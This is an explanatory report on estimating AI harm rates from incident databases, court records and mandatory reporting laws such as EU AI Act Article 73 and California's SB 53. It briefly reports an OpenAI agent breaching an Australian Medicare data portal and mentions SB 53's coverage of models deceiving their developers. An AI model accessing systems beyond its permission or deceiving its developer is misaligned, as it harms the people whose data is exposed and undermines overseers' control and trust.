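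Mileage data can also change the interpretation of a trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The researchers attribute the number of incidents to increased driving, not declining safety. But the fall in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so these data don't show that the cars became safer.

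Most AI products have no public measure of use comparable to mileage. To study deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), Abraham and colleagues estimated usage from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs. Bookmarks show developers' interest in a program, but one person can bookmark it and never use it while another makes thousands of fakes. The researchers accept that their deepfake results describe patterns of reporting relative to the tools' availability and don't measure risk.

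The researchers suggest that experts use the databases to judge what phase a harm has reached, rather than to calculate an exact rate. To demonstrate this, they used news reports about self-driving cars to identify when two operators, Waymo and Cruise, began or stopped driving in California. This is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history. In a better test, experts would classify a less familiar harm before seeing its true rate.

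Databases also define incidents differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The AIAAIC Repository covers events that have become public, including some that only might have caused harm. There is no agreed way to count one fault that affects many people.

Suppose the invented deployment's ten dangerous doses all come from the same fault. Two users fall ill, and no journalist hears about it. The number of incidents then depends entirely on the rule:

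| Rule | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Count every dangerous answer, including near misses | 10 |
| Count only answers that caused harm | 2 |
| Count each underlying fault once | 1 |
| Count only events that became public | 0 |

An analyst who combines databases with different rules could therefore mistake a change in their mix for a change in risk.

Court filings are a better source for one kind of failure. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about filings in which AI invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. These failures are easier to verify than most complaints, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the citation. But Charlotin's database includes them only if a judge or an opposing lawyer notices the problem and a court mentions it in a decision. The count will rise if courts check citations more carefully,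 even if lawyers submit no more false ones.

Researchers could also search court records systematically by drawing a random sample of filings and looking up every citation, including those in filings that nobody had challenged. If they checked 3,000 filings and found no invented cases, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.1% of filings. If they found some, they could check what share of them the public database had recorded. They still couldn't calculate how often chatbots invent citations, because lawyers remove some false citations before filing and many filings involve no AI.

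### What mandatory reporting adds

Laws can require companies to report serious incidents, so that reports don't have to come from victims and journalists. This should help because companies have the logs and can search them. The table compares two such laws, as described by Sidhu and colleagues.

| | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones |
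| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that define it); some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
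| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and developers send their reports to the California Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act has since adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

The European rules are taking longer to come into force. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes amendments to the AI Act that the EU published in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they postpone the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so authorities will probably receive few reports under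 it before those rules apply.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. It planned further work on the guidance during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

Both laws leave out many chatbot failures. If a general-purpose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to one person, it may not be a high-risk system under the EU Act, and the case probably wouldn't meet any of SB 53's criteria. Article 73 also excludes near misses, and SB 53 includes only a few, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

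Near misses are useful for estimation because they are more common than injuries. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose 200 times a month and 1% of these answers lead to a serious injury. The operator can search its log for the 200 answers, but a law that requires reporting only injuries would produce about two reports, and only if somebody traced the injuries back to the chatbot. If the operator then halved the number of dangerous answers, the fall from 200 to 100 would be obvious, while a fall from two injuries to one could easily be chance.

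A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee that companies report them all, as decades of missing reports from medical device makers show. Companies can report only what they detect, and the most careful ones may report the most. Turning mandatory reports into rates also requires a measure of use. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report mileage, but Sidhu and colleagues describe the common elements of AI incident reports as timelines, the systems involved, causes and impact, none of which measures use.

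The date of a count also matters, because serious incidents can take months to reach the authorities. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A count in August of incidents known to the government would have missed it.

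A delay of about three months is much longer than the 15 days that either law allows, but neither law would necessarily have produced a faster warning. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the breach may not have met their thresholds for harm. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to officials in California, not Australia.

Analysts can sometimes correct for reporting delays with *nowcasting*, which uses past delays to estimate how many cases have yet to be reported. If 60% of incidents usually reach a database within three months, 12 incidents known after three months suggest a total of about 20. This works poorly when delays vary. Abraham and colleagues report that self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, while the median delay for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day. Because the method multiplies the number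 of known cases, it also gives an estimate of zero when no cases are known yet.

Regulators can request information from companies instead of waiting for reports. Under Article 91 of the EU Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, who can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and where the EU was affected. To interpret the answers, the Commission would also need to know how each company defined an incident, how it searched for incidents and how much people used its models.

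### Confirmed cases as a lower bound

Even when nobody can estimate the total, confirmed cases show that there were at least that many. Suppose reviewers confirm the nine dangerous doses that the classifier found, and a user's complaint leads them to the tenth. The operator can then say that at least ten answers recommended a dangerous dose that month. This is a valid lower bound if four conditions hold:

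- Reviewers have checked every case against the written definition.
- They have merged duplicate reports, so that each answer counts once.
- Every case comes from the product and period in question.
- If the claim is about injuries, there is good evidence that the chatbot's answer contributed to each one.

The 93 complaints to the FTC don't meet these conditions, so they don't show that ChatGPT harmed at least 93 people. Checking them could establish a lower bound, but that bound would probably be below 93 because some complaints concern billing or fake websites.

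Dividing the number of confirmed cases by the number of answers gives a lower bound on the rate. An outsider who doesn't know how many answers the chatbot gave can divide by an upper limit instead. If there are five confirmed cases and the chatbot gave at most 500 million answers, the rate was at least one in 100 million.

These bounds apply only to the period the analyst studied. If the invented deployment had ten dangerous doses this month, its long-run average could still be as low as about five a month, because the monthly count varies by chance.

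A lower bound can be enough to justify action. If the operator had decided in advance that more than five dangerous doses a month would be unacceptable, ten confirmed cases in a month would show that the limit had been exceeded, however many others the search had missed. But lower bounds can't be used to rank companies by safety. An operator that searches its logs and confirms ten cases may have a safer chatbot than a competitor that has confirmed none because it has never looked.
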